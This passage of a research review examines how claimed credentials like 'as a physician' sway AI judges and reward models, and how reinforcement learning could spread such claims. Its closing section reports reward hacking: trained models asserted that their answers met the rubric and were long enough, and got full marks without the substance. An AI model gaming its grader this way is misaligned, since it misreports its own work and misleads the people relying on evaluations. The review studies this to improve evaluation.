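| Expert endorsement or adverse expert verdict | — | — | — | Endorsement added 0.06 points out of 5 for flawed mathematics (Hwang and colleagues); opposing notes overturned 11–38% of correct verdicts (Brown and colleagues) |
| Author label | Net opinion change of 23.0% for trusted and 6.6% for distrusted sources (Hovland and Weiss); average $d$ of 0.35 (Kumkale and colleagues) | Academic titles raise it (human studies that Schuster and colleagues cite) | Conclusion "justified" in 58% of cases for trusted and 42% for distrusted sources (Hovland and Weiss); 23% recommend rejection for a famous author, 48% for none, 65% for an unknown one (Huber and colleagues) | 18-point verdict shift for "expert" against "unknown", GPT-4o (Marioriyad and colleagues)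 |
| Citation | — | — | — | GPT-4o changed 21.3% of verdicts, and 7.5% on plain repetition (Ye and colleagues) |
| Comment crediting a beginner | — | — | — | 1.1 to 9.7 points fewer programs accepted, six main judges (Moon and colleagues) |

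## Grading medical and legal advice

A literature search found no experiment that adds a claim such as "as a licensed physician" or "as a practising lawyer" to a piece of advice and measures how a model judge's score changes. Such a study may exist, but for now any estimate has to come from related evidence. The closest experiment attributed answers to students, physicians and lawyers of different ranks, but it tested models that were taking exams rather than grading them. Other studies compared the grades of model judges with those of physicians and lawyers. They didn't test credentials, but they show where a model judge's grades are unreliable, which is where a credential could most easily change them.

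### Answers attributed to students, physicians and lawyers

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions from one collection of algebra problems, one of law exams and two of medical exams. The models were small by 2026 standards, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question once without a hint and eight times with one added line, such as "A board-certified physician thinks the answer is B." The line named a person of one of four ranks and supported either the correct answer or a wrong one, without giving reasons.

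The medical ranks were first-year student, third-year student, chief resident (a senior doctor in specialist training) and board-certified physician. The legal ranks were undergraduate law student, third-year law student, law clerk and senior legal counsel. The table shows, in percentage points, how the lines changed one model's accuracy in each field. Without a hint, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 54.3% of MedQA, a collection of medical questions. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, correctly answered 46.0% of the law questions.

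| Who supports the answer | Medicine, correct answer | Medicine, wrong answer | Law, correct answer | Law, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year medical or undergraduate law student | −12.7 | −1.9 | +28.4 | −14.7 |
| Third-year student | −4.9 | −3.3 | +39.1 | −25.4 |
| Chief resident or law clerk | +11.6 | −9.3 | +37.3 | −21.5 |
| Board-certified physician or senior counsel | +38.1 | −35.6 | +52.2 | −39.7 |

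DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 18.7% when a physician supported a wrong answer, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. It fell by only 1.9 points when the supporter was a first-year student. The lines stating this support differ only in the person's title, so the title accounts for the gap of about 34 points in accuracy.

Mammen and colleagues did not test a hint without a named source, such as "Someone thinks the answer is B", so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from trust in the physician and how much from distrust of the student. The first column suggests that distrust plays a part. DeepSeek-R1 did 12.7 points worse when a first-year student supported the *correct* answer than when it had no hint, according to the paper's table, although the text describes this change as "near zero". Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B also lost 8 to 9 points on the same questions.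 The beginner comments on correct programs had a similar effect on judges of code.

In law, the effect did not rise steadily with rank. A third-year student's opinion had slightly more influence on Gemma 3 than a law clerk's, whichever answer they supported. This may be because "clerk" can mean either a judge's legal assistant or an office worker.

Gemma 3 was much easier to sway in law than in medicine. A third-year student's wrong opinion lowered its accuracy by 25.4 points on the law questions and by 1.7 on MedQA. When the highest-ranking person supported a wrong answer, Gemma 3 kept its original answer on 27% of the law questions and 61% of the MedQA questions. Without help, it answered 62.8% of the MedQA questions correctly and a smaller share of the law questions, so its uncertainty about law may explain the difference better than anything particular to legal titles.

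### Confidence in the wrong answer

Mammen and colleagues also measured how sure the models were. If a model assigns probability $p_k$ to option $k$, the entropy of its answer is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it gives every option equal probability. A drop in entropy therefore means the model has become more confident, whether or not it is right.

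On the medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 became less sure of its answers when either of the two students or the chief resident gave a wrong opinion, with entropy rising by 0.11 to 0.13. It became more sure when the physician gave a wrong opinion, with entropy falling by 0.26, although over 80% of its answers were then wrong. On the law questions, wrong opinions lowered Gemma 3's entropy by 0.01 for the undergraduate, 0.08 for the third-year student, 0.06 for the clerk and 0.24 for the senior counsel.

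Correct opinions in law lowered entropy by 0.09, 0.18, 0.13 and 0.29, in the same order. So Gemma 3 became nearly as confident when the senior counsel was wrong as when they were right. In medicine, a first-year student's correct opinion raised DeepSeek-R1's entropy by 0.14, and a chief resident's lowered it by 0.08.

In some evaluations, a person rechecks only the AI judge's low-confidence grades. If a physician's name on an answer leads the judge to give a wrong grade with high confidence, the reviewer will never see that answer.

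A serious weakness of the experiment, however, is that the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters directly instead of letting the models write anything, so the four "reasoning models" in the study apparently had no chance to reason. Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 25.7% of the MedQA questions right, about the rate expected from guessing. Its accuracy rose by 22 points when a first-year student supported a wrong answer, which suggests that the 25.7% figure is a poor measure of the model's knowledge. This setup can't support Mammen and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models remain susceptible despite their long chains of thought. Brown and colleagues provide better evidence, because their judges could reason and check the work and still often gave in to an expert's verdict.

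### From answering a question to grading an answer

A judge often has to answer the question itself, much as these models did in the exam. Suppose it has to grade the wrong answer about warfarin and ibuprofen. If the evaluator supplies a reference answer that warns of bleeding, the judge can compare the two texts. Without a reference, it has to decide whether the combination is safe and then compare the graded text with its own conclusion.

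A credential could affect the grade at the earlier step, when the judge decides what the correct answer is. If a response says ibuprofen is safe in a case where it is not, and the judge accepts this because a physician says so, it will give the response a high score. The judge can reward dangerous advice in this way even if it applies its rubric carefully and adds no marks for the author's status.

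The exam results suggest roughly how often this could happen with a weak judge. DeepSeek-R1 lost 35.6 of its 54.3 points when a physician supported a wrong answer, so at least 66% of its correct answers became wrong. In law, at least 86% of Gemma 3's correct answers became wrong when the senior counsel supported a wrong answer. These harmful flip rates are for answers, not grades. Opus 4.7, a far stronger model with tools, lost 38% of its correct verdicts in Brown and colleagues' test.

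This experiment is also more relevant to expertise claims than most tests of endorsements because of how the hint is worded. "A physician thinks the answer is B" attributes the opinion to a physician, much like "As a physician, I think the answer is B." But the hint comes from whoever wrote the question, not from the party being graded.

Unlike a multiple-choice letter, real advice also gives reasons, which a judge can check. If an answer begins "as a physician" and then explains that ibuprofen "has no effect on bleeding", the judge has a specific error to catch. But a plausible false explanation might make an answer more persuasive than the letter alone. Mammen and colleagues did not test answers with either kind of explanation.

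### Looking for the effect inside the model

The researchers also tried to locate the models' response to authority. They wrote correct answers to the same questions in different styles, from a professor's to a high-school student's, without naming the supposed author. They then recorded the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads, and took the average difference between the two extremes at each layer $l$:

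$$\mathbf{v}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{a}_l^{\text{prof}(i)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{a}_l^{\text{student}(i)}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_l^{\text{prof}(i)}$ holds the activations for the $i$-th answer in the professor's style. The resulting steering vector is a direction in the model's internal space that separates expert-sounding from novice-sounding text. Subtracting this vector while the model answered medical questions brought its accuracy back toward the level without hints, even though a physician still supported the wrong answer. Adding it made the models more likely to trust people of low rank. Both worked best in the middle third of the layers.

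Expert style and an expert's title may affect the model partly through the same internal features. If so, a judge might respond to an answer written in a physician's style much as it responds to the words "as a physician", and deleting those words from the answer would remove only part of the effect.

The evidence for this is preliminary. In the printed examples, the professor's answer is more precise as well as more formal, so the vector may represent quality or detail rather than authority. One of the examples listed under medicine is a question about how neural networks store information. Mammen and colleagues report no comparison with a random vector, and they don't say whether subtracting their vector makes a model ignore *correct* medical opinions too. Subtracting it might make the model less responsive to hints of any kind.

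### What a doctor persona changes

Developers often tell a medical chatbot to act as a doctor. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows why, even if clinicians prefer the resulting answers, their preference isn't evidence that claiming to be a doctor improves how people see an answer.

In one study, five medical language models had to choose whether a patient should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The models were tested with persona prompts, such as "You are an emergency department physician", and with no persona. One set of cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply), and another from 201 people with symptoms typical of routine care.

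The emergency personas, a physician and a nurse, raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones. The prompt asked for a single letter as the final answer, so the change came from different decisions rather than from how the models described themselves.

This seems to be partly because the personas made the models more likely to send people to the emergency department. For one model, the share of cases it labelled as emergencies rose by up to 21 percentage points. That tendency should help when most patients may be having a stroke and hurt when most have minor complaints. Telling the emergency physician persona to be "bold" or "cautious" had no predictable effect. In the largest model, the cautious version labelled 72% of cases as emergencies and the bold version 69%, while in another model the figures were 85% and 87%.

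Abdullahi and colleagues then compared answers to patients' questions about risky medical decisions. Three clinicians picked the better of two answers without knowing which prompt had produced each. When they were at least 50% confident in a choice, they preferred the medical persona's answer for safety 77.5% of the time. They were much less sure about the quality of reasoning in the triage cases, where they preferred the medical persona 59.2% of the time.

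The clinicians may have liked the advice, the tone or a mention of medical experience, and the result doesn't show which. An experimenter could find out by deleting any claim to be a physician from the persona's answers and adding the same claim to the plain ones. The three clinicians also co-wrote the paper, which is another reason to be cautious about their preferences.

Abdullahi and colleagues take the clinicians' choices as support for their three model judges, which also tended to rank medical personas higher on safety. But the way they selected the cases counts against this. They chose 50 pairs on which all three judges agreed, with the judges preferring the medical persona in 25 and the non-medical answer in the other 25. A clinician who always agreed with the judges would therefore have picked the medical persona 50% of the time. If the clinicians' confident choices were spread evenly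 over the two groups, they must have disagreed with the judges in at least 55% of the pairs where the judges preferred the non-medical answer.

### How well judges agree with physicians

A claimed credential is less useful to an AI judge that reliably reaches the same verdict as a physician. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges on medical text. In 13 studies that reported how often a judge agreed with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

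Some of that agreement is luck. If 90% of the answers are good, two graders who both approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without looking closely at anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In one study in the review, a judge agreed with experts in 80% of cases but had a kappa of 0.59, which implies that they would have agreed in about 51% by chance. The median kappa was 0.78 across the ten studies that had one.

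Results differ widely between criteria and tasks, which the averages don't show. The table gives some of the results Li and colleagues collected. Only figures of the same type can be compared directly.

| What the judge assessed | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Whether 13,290 statements about hospital stays were factual | 89% agreement |
| Adequacy and safety of answers on lung cancer care, three judges together | 90% agreement |
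| Quality of mental-health counselling | 73% agreement |
| Whether a medical term was the right match, too broad, too narrow or unrelated | 66% agreement |
| Clinical risk, in four grades | κ = 0.67 |
| Validity of medical concepts, unaltered | κ = 0.78 |
| Validity of medical concepts, altered by the researchers | κ = 0.24 |
| Safety of counselling responses, on five subjective scales | correlation of 0.48 |

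Li and colleagues conclude that judges do better on narrow tasks with clear rubrics than on open-ended or subjective ones. The results mostly fit, but the lowest agreement rate comes from matching medical terms, which is narrow and fairly objective. Judges can apparently fail on fine distinctions even when there is a right answer. The drop from 0.78 to 0.24 is more worrying for anyone who grades advice. Both figures come from Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and the lower one suggests that the judge had trouble with tampered content. Like that content, a dangerous answer with a reassuring credential is wrong but looks right.

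A judge's measured agreement with experts also depends on which experts it is compared with. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. A developer who reports the first figure instead of the second will make the judge look far more dependable.

Judges may also confuse one criterion with another. The review describes studies in which they mistook clear organization for completeness and an assertive tone for professional credibility. Such judges may also treat the phrase "as a physician" as a sign of credibility, though the review reports no test of it. GPT-4o was the most common judge in the 134 studies, so some of these failures may be rarer in newer models.

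Newer judges come close to physicians when they only have to decide whether a short answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine model judges grade answers to 3,800 questions based on German medical students' flashcards. Five language models wrote the 19,000 answers. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.709 for physicians measured against their colleagues. All nine judges were small or inexpensive models, so larger ones might do better.

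The physicians agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.612 between pairs, even though they could see a reference answer. If a claimed credential swayed an AI judge on an answer the physicians disagreed on, the effect would be hard to detect, because some physicians would support whichever verdict the judge gave.

Physicians and judges differed more clearly in how they used the option to abstain when unsure. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult. Seven of the nine judges abstained on about half a percent of the answers or fewer, and two of the strongest never did. When a judge gives a verdict in a doubtful case, a claim in the graded text that a physician wrote it may be the only information left to decide the verdict.

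Agreement on correctness is also weak evidence of agreement on the other qualities of medical advice. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of five model judges with clinicians in which even the best judge matched human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. Combining several judges helped little. Bokov and colleagues therefore calibrated their own judge, GPT-OSS-120B, separately on each criterion, choosing the instructions that brought its scores closest to the physicians'. The judge could see the true diagnosis only when it graded the final conclusion. When it graded safety or the treatment plan, it had to rely on its own medical knowledge, so an expert's opinion could change the standard it applied as well as the score it gave.

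### Two rubrics for the warfarin answer

The rubric determines how much a credential can legitimately count toward the score. Suppose a rubric contains the question "Does the answer warn that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding?" An answer that wrongly calls the combination safe scores 0. It should still score 0 if it begins with "I am answering this as a practising physician", because that sentence contains no warning. The rubric's writer has already supplied the medical knowledge, so the judge only needs to check whether the answer includes the warning.

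Another rubric includes the question "Does the answer sound professional?" Under this rubric, a claim to be a physician may well deserve extra marks, since introducing oneself as a physician is part of sounding like one. A judge that raises the score is following its instructions, so the fault lies in the rubric, even if the evaluator calls the result authority bias.

Most real rubrics combine both kinds of question. Imagine a third answer, correct but chatty: "Nope, don't mix those! You could get a nasty bleed. Ask your doctor first." Suppose a judge gives these scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

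| Answer | Warns of bleeding | Sounds professional |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wrong, with the claim to be a physician | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correct, chatty | 1 | 0.2 |

If the warning has weight $w$ and the professional tone has weight $1-w$, the wrong answer with the claim beats the correct one when

$$0.8\,(1-w) > w + 0.2\,(1-w), \quad\text{that is, if } w < 0.375.$$

Without the claim, the wrong answer would win only if the warning counted for less than about 17% of the total. So if the warning counts for 25%, for example, the claim alone reverses the ranking. The scores are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any rubric that lets style make up for missing safety information. In a simple average of eight criteria, like the one Bokov and colleagues report, each criterion counts for 12.5%.

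Bokov and colleagues' physicians graded under a rule that kept good organization from outweighing a serious error. If an answer contained an invented clinical fact, such as a test result that was not in the patient's record, it received 0 for factual accuracy. A diagnosis or treatment plan that relied on that fact could score at most 1 out of 3. But the rule's examples all concern the patient and the treatment, so an AI system that falsely called itself a physician might not lose marks under it.

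The question "Is this advice safe?" is less strict than the question about bleeding because it leaves the medical decision to the judge. The judge may answer yes if it fails to recognize the interaction, or if it defers to a claimed physician who disagrees. The bleeding question also needs careful wording. If it were "Does the answer mention bleeding?", a response that said "As a physician, I can assure you that there is no risk of bleeding" would get full marks.

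Checklists and general ratings can produce quite different assessments of the same conversation. In *DischargeBench* (2026), Jang, Jang and colleagues had language models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. A model judge rated the conversations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as naturalness, clarity and clinical relevance. It also answered yes-or-no questions about whether they covered specific topics, such as new medications and reasons to return to the hospital.

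GPT-5.5 averaged a perfect 5.00 for clinical relevance but covered only about 70% of the checklist, weighted by importance. Everything a model says can be accurate while it leaves out important things, so someone who saw only the relevance score wouldn't know that anything was missing.

The two methods also ranked the models differently. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, scored 4.55 for naturalness and covered 63% of the required information on the checklist, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 2.42 and covered 65%. Jang and colleagues did not add credentials to the conversations, but a claim to be a nurse or physician could have affected the impression scores much more than the answers to checklist questions such as "Did the educator say when to return to the hospital?"

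### Why law leaves more room for a credential

Model judges can also misjudge professional legal work. On the qualifying exam for Poland's appeal board for public procurement, a model judge gave higher marks than the human examining committee. Such leniency is dangerous in law because a well-written argument can rest on a provision that doesn't apply.

A model judge's scores can also agree well with an expert's overall but poorly on one criterion. Suppose a judge grades draft patents, and its scores correlate with a patent attorney's at 0.7 overall but at only 0.1 for the strength of the patent claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects. Squaring the correlations shows that the judge's scores account for 49% of the variation in the attorney's scores overall, but only 1% for claim strength. A correlation can also be low because nearly all the scores are alike, and a second attorney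 might disagree with the first. Still, clients pay patent attorneys above all for claims that will hold up, and the judge's scores would be almost useless for predicting the attorney's opinion of those claims.

Neither the Polish exam nor this invented example involves a credential. But a judge that can barely assess the substance would have to base its score on something else, possibly a statement that a lawyer wrote the text.

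Legal advice, unlike the advice about warfarin, also depends on place. Suppose someone asks, "My builder broke our written contract. How long do I have to sue?" The limit is usually six years in England but generally four in California. If neither the question nor the rubric names a jurisdiction, the judge can't tell whether "six years" is right. A claim of expertise, such as "As a lawyer, I can tell you that it's six years," might still lead it to accept the answer as correct.

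The claim "as an English solicitor" states a profession and also indicates which country's law the answer is based on. A higher score may be fair if the person asking lives in England, because the claim makes the answer more useful to her, but if she lives in California, it shows that the answer is wrong for her. An experimenter who added this claim and found a change in score would not know whether the judge had reacted to the profession or to the country. The control sentence would have to name the country without the credential, for example "I am answering this under English law."

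Other questions have no settled answer. Two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a clause that bars an employee from joining a competitor is too broad to enforce, and nobody can be sure until a court decides. An AI judge can use a rubric to check whether the answer discusses the length of the ban and the area it covers, but not whether the conclusion is correct. It must still choose between two reasonable arguments, and cues about expertise seem to have the most influence on close decisions. With the mathematics solutions, for example, an expert endorsement mainly turned ties into wins.

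Contested questions also make the effect harder to measure, because the harmful flip rate can't be calculated unless the correct verdict is known. Without it, an experimenter can still measure how far the credential moves the scores or how often it changes the winner, but not how often it causes a mistake. Law and medicine both have contested questions, so a test of "as a lawyer" or "as a physician" should include them as well as settled ones. A judge that ignores the claim when the answer is clear may still follow it when the answer is disputed.

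## When a stated credential is evidence, and what training on the scores does to it

A judge may be right to raise a score because the author claims to be a physician. A patient is sensible to trust a pharmacist over a stranger, especially if she can't check what either tells her. Most experiments on model judges can't show whether such trust is misplaced in practice, because the researchers attached the credential to answers regardless of quality, or only to wrong ones, so it was no evidence that an answer was good. In real use, a credential's value as evidence depends on who claims it and how often those people are right.

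### What a claim can be worth

Suppose 60% of the answers to a set of medical questions are right, and "as a physician" appears in 30% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer with the claim is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 69\%$$

An answer without the claim has about a 57% probability of being right. The claim is 1.5 times as common in right answers as in wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.5, whatever the individual rates are.

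A judge that knows little about the subject can gain much more from a real expert. In the exam experiment by Mammen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 gained 38.1 points from a physician's correct opinions and lost 35.6 from wrong ones. If the physician is right with probability $p$, the model gains on average when

$$38.1\,p > 35.6\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is, if } p > 0.48.$$

A physician who is right 80% of the time would raise the model's accuracy from 54% to about 78%, assuming the physician is equally likely to be wrong on questions the model knows and questions it doesn't. The cue was another person's opinion, but the arithmetic would be the same for an author's claim. Deferring to true credentials can be a good policy for a weak judge.

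Bayes' rule also limits how far a judge should defer to the claim. A judge that has read the answer starts from its own estimate instead of the 60% average. If it puts the chance that the answer is right at 5%, the claim should raise that to only about 7%. A factor of 1.5 can move an estimate from below 50% to above it only if the estimate starts between 40% and 50%, so a claim this weak should change the judge's verdict only in close cases.

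Even that may be too generous, because the calculation assumes that the claim tells the judge something the text doesn't. Physicians may be right more often about warfarin because they remember to mention bleeding. A judge that has already given the answer credit for the bleeding warning would count the same advantage twice if it added a bonus for the title.

### Free claims and false ones

Anyone can type "as a physician". If the phrase raises grades, people who write wrong answers have as much reason to use it as anyone else. Suppose 60% of all answers are right. Once the phrase appears in 30% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an answer that includes it still has a 60% chance of being right. The same is true if every answer includes it. If the phrase later appears in 40% of wrong answers and still 30% of right ones, the chance falls to 53%, and the claim counts against the answer.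 A licence number that the evaluator looks up is better evidence because it's harder to fake.

When an AI system writes the answer, a claim to hold a medical licence is false, so the usual reason for giving it weight, that training and examinations make physicians more reliable, doesn't apply. Under Bayes' rule, a false claim can still be evidence if it appears at different rates in right and wrong answers. A model might write "as a physician" mainly on topics where it learned from physicians' replies, and those answers might be better than average. But an evaluator would have to measure that pattern for each model, and a developer could remove it by adding one line to the prompt. An invented licence is also a reason to suspect that other details are invented, whether or not the rubric penalizes false claims.

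The case for counting a credential is therefore strongest when people wrote the responses, someone has verified their credentials, and the judge can't assess the content. It is weakest when a capable judge grades another model's answer to a question with a known solution.

### Track records, titles and evidence

A source's past accuracy is a better guide than its title. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether language models use such a record. In the basic comparison, two sources disagreed about a fact, such as where an object was. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports and four of the other's. The researchers then swapped the records and changed nothing else. In a separate prompt, they asked the model which source had the better record.

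If the records reflect the sources' true accuracy and exactly one source is right, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the more reliable one. A model that always followed the more reliable source would therefore change its choice whenever the records were swapped. The table shows six of the 13 models, and its last column shows how much their choices depended on whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one.

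| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of separate observations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify the more reliable source, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use that information in its choices. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 relied more on whether the evidence was independent. Independence had little effect on GPT-6 Sol's choices in this test. In another test that varied independence differently, its choices shifted by 42.3 points, so these figures aren't fixed traits of a model.

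The wording of the prompt also matters. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts in plain prose at the end, the effect of swapping records on Qwen3.5-27B rose from 1.0 to 25.6 points. When they instead listed the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence, the effect rose to 64.4 points. When a trusted record stated the answer outright, all six models in the table chose correctly at least 96.8% of the time.

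None of these sources had a professional title, so we can't tell from the experiment how much weight the models would give a physician. Schuster and colleagues tested titles and found only a weak effect, but their sources had no track record. Their models reacted more to whether a source was named. All 13 preferred a fact attributed to somebody, even an invented social media user, over one marked "No source available". Repeating a less credible source's claim could also reverse the models' preference for the more credible source. An answer might therefore gain as much from naming any author, or from repeating a claim, as from the word "physician".

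Neither study tested how judges respond when a stated credential conflicts with a track record. Such a test could pair a physician who got four of their last eight answers right with a layperson who got seven of eight right. A judge that sided with the physician would be treating the credential as more than a substitute for missing information about accuracy.

### How training enlarges a small bonus

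In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores also shape later answers. The model being trained writes answers, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may also come from a reward model, which is trained on comparisons between answers to give each answer a single number.

To stop the trained model $\pi$ from drifting too far from the original model $\pi_0$, developers often subtract a penalty with weight $k$. Training then maximizes

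$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - k\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/k}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $k\log Z - k\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r(y)/k}$ and rescales.

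Now suppose the judge adds a bonus $b$ to any answer that contains an expertise claim, and that answers with the claim are otherwise no better or worse than the rest. Every answer with the claim gets an extra factor of $e^{b/k}$. If the original model makes the claim in a share $p_0$ of its answers and the trained model in a share $p$, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{b/k}$$

For a rough value of $b$, we can use the pairwise mathematics test by Hwang and colleagues, in which an expert endorsed only solution A. Counting each tie as half a win, A's share rose from 47.5% to 50.5%. The standard model for such comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the log-odds of a win equal to the difference between the two rewards. The bonus is then the change in log-odds:

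$$b = \ln\frac{0.505}{0.495} - \ln\frac{0.475}{0.525} \approx 0.12$$

With $k = 0.05$, the odds of making the claim rise by a factor of $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. A claim that started in 1% of answers would end up in about 10%. The table shows how strongly the final percentage depends on both numbers, again with a starting rate of 1%.

| Bonus $b$ | Change in A's share that implies it | $k = 0.1$ | $k = 0.05$ | $k = 0.02$ |
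|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | 3 points down | 0.3% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.04 | 1 point up | 1.5% | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| 0.12 | 3 points up | 3.2% | 10% | 80% |
| 0.24 | 6 points up | 10% | 55% | 99.9% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts for any real system. The bonus comes from one small judge and 100 questions, and the true effect could easily be one point or six. The cue was an endorsement, and a first-person claim might get a smaller bonus. The starting rate and the penalty weights are invented.

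A claim of authority can also lower a response's score, as it did with GPT-4o on most of the mathematics that carried endorsements. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adding authority statements to wrong answers raised judges' accuracy by 8% on one set of human preferences, possibly because the statements made the judges check more carefully. Training a model on such a judge's scores would make these claims rarer.

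The formula also assumes that training runs until there is nothing more to gain, but real training usually stops earlier. A model can only learn from the answers it writes, so a claim that the original model never makes can't spread. If the model writes eight answers per question and makes the claim in 1% of them, only about 8% of the questions will produce at least one example for the judge to reward.

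A rubric can give the claim a bonus even if the judge is unbiased. In the earlier example, the claim raised the mark for sounding professional from 0.4 to 0.8. If that is one of eight equally weighted criteria, the total rises by 0.05. With $k = 0.05$ on that scale, the odds of the claim rise by a factor of 2.7, which takes its probability from 1% to 2.7%.

Claims can even spread when the judge gives no credit for them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which models trained on human preferences learn to agree with the user. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of the change depends on the covariance between the behaviour and the reward in the original model's answers. For expertise claims and light training, that gives

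$$p - p_0 \approx \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{k}\left(\bar r_{\text{claim}} - \bar r_{\text{no claim}}\right)$$

where the two averages are the mean rewards of answers with and without the claim. If a model tends to call itself a physician in long, detailed answers, and the judge likes detail, the claim will become more common along with the detail. A rise in claims after training therefore doesn't prove that the judge rewards them. To show that, a researcher would have to delete the claims and grade the answers again.

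Training also weakens the evidence that could have justified a bonus. In the Bayes example, the claim appears in 30% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and an answer with the claim has a 69% chance of being right. If training multiplies the odds of the claim by 11 in both groups and leaves 60% of the answers right, the claim appears in 83% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones, and an answer with the claim has only a 63% chance of being right.

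A judge that gave the claim exactly the weight it deserved at the start would do even more damage in training, although that weight is correct for grading a fixed set of answers. Its bonus would be $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, more than three times the estimate from the mathematics test. With $k = 0.05$, the claim would end up in over 99% of both right and wrong answers, so it would no longer indicate whether an answer was right.

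### What researchers have measured

A limited search found no studies measuring whether reward models favour claims of expertise, or how often a model makes such claims before and after training. Research on reward-model bias has focused on features that are easier to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, covers length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

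*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent study of judges' preferences, also leaves out stated credentials. It had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, including confidence, assertiveness and persuasiveness. Even when two judges preferred different answers, they agreed in 85.9% of comparisons on which answer had more of a given attribute. Much of their disagreement came from how much weight they gave each attribute. If the same is true of credentials, most judges will detect "as a physician", but the size and even the direction of its effect on their preferences will vary. We then couldn't predict the result of training with one judge by testing another.

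Researchers have, however, seen training make a similar kind of statement more common. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on science questions, with Qwen3-32B judging the answers against rubrics. One group of models first imitated answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric. After this group had gone through 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

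One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The trained model wrote that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was "at least 7000 words long" and that it met the rubric's criteria. The judge gave this response full marks, but gave 0.648 to an answer with actual formulas from a model trained differently.

Wang and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text. The average score for all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In the other group, the larger model had guided the smaller one word by word through its own drafts. The search flagged only 1.7% of that group's answers, and regrading lowered the average from 0.894 to 0.889. How a model learns before reinforcement learning can therefore matter a great deal, perhaps because it determines which claims are available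 to reward.

These answers contained praise for their own quality but no claims about their author. The result fits what Moon and colleagues found in graded code, where "correct code" influenced most judges more than a comment crediting an expert. If a judge gives a larger bonus for "this answer is correct" than for "I am an expert", the formula predicts that training will favour the claim of correctness. But the keyword search didn't cover credentials, so it wouldn't have shown whether they spread as well.

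*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar behaviour. Models learned to write long evaluations of their own answers, and these evaluations fooled the judge that checked the answers against a rubric.

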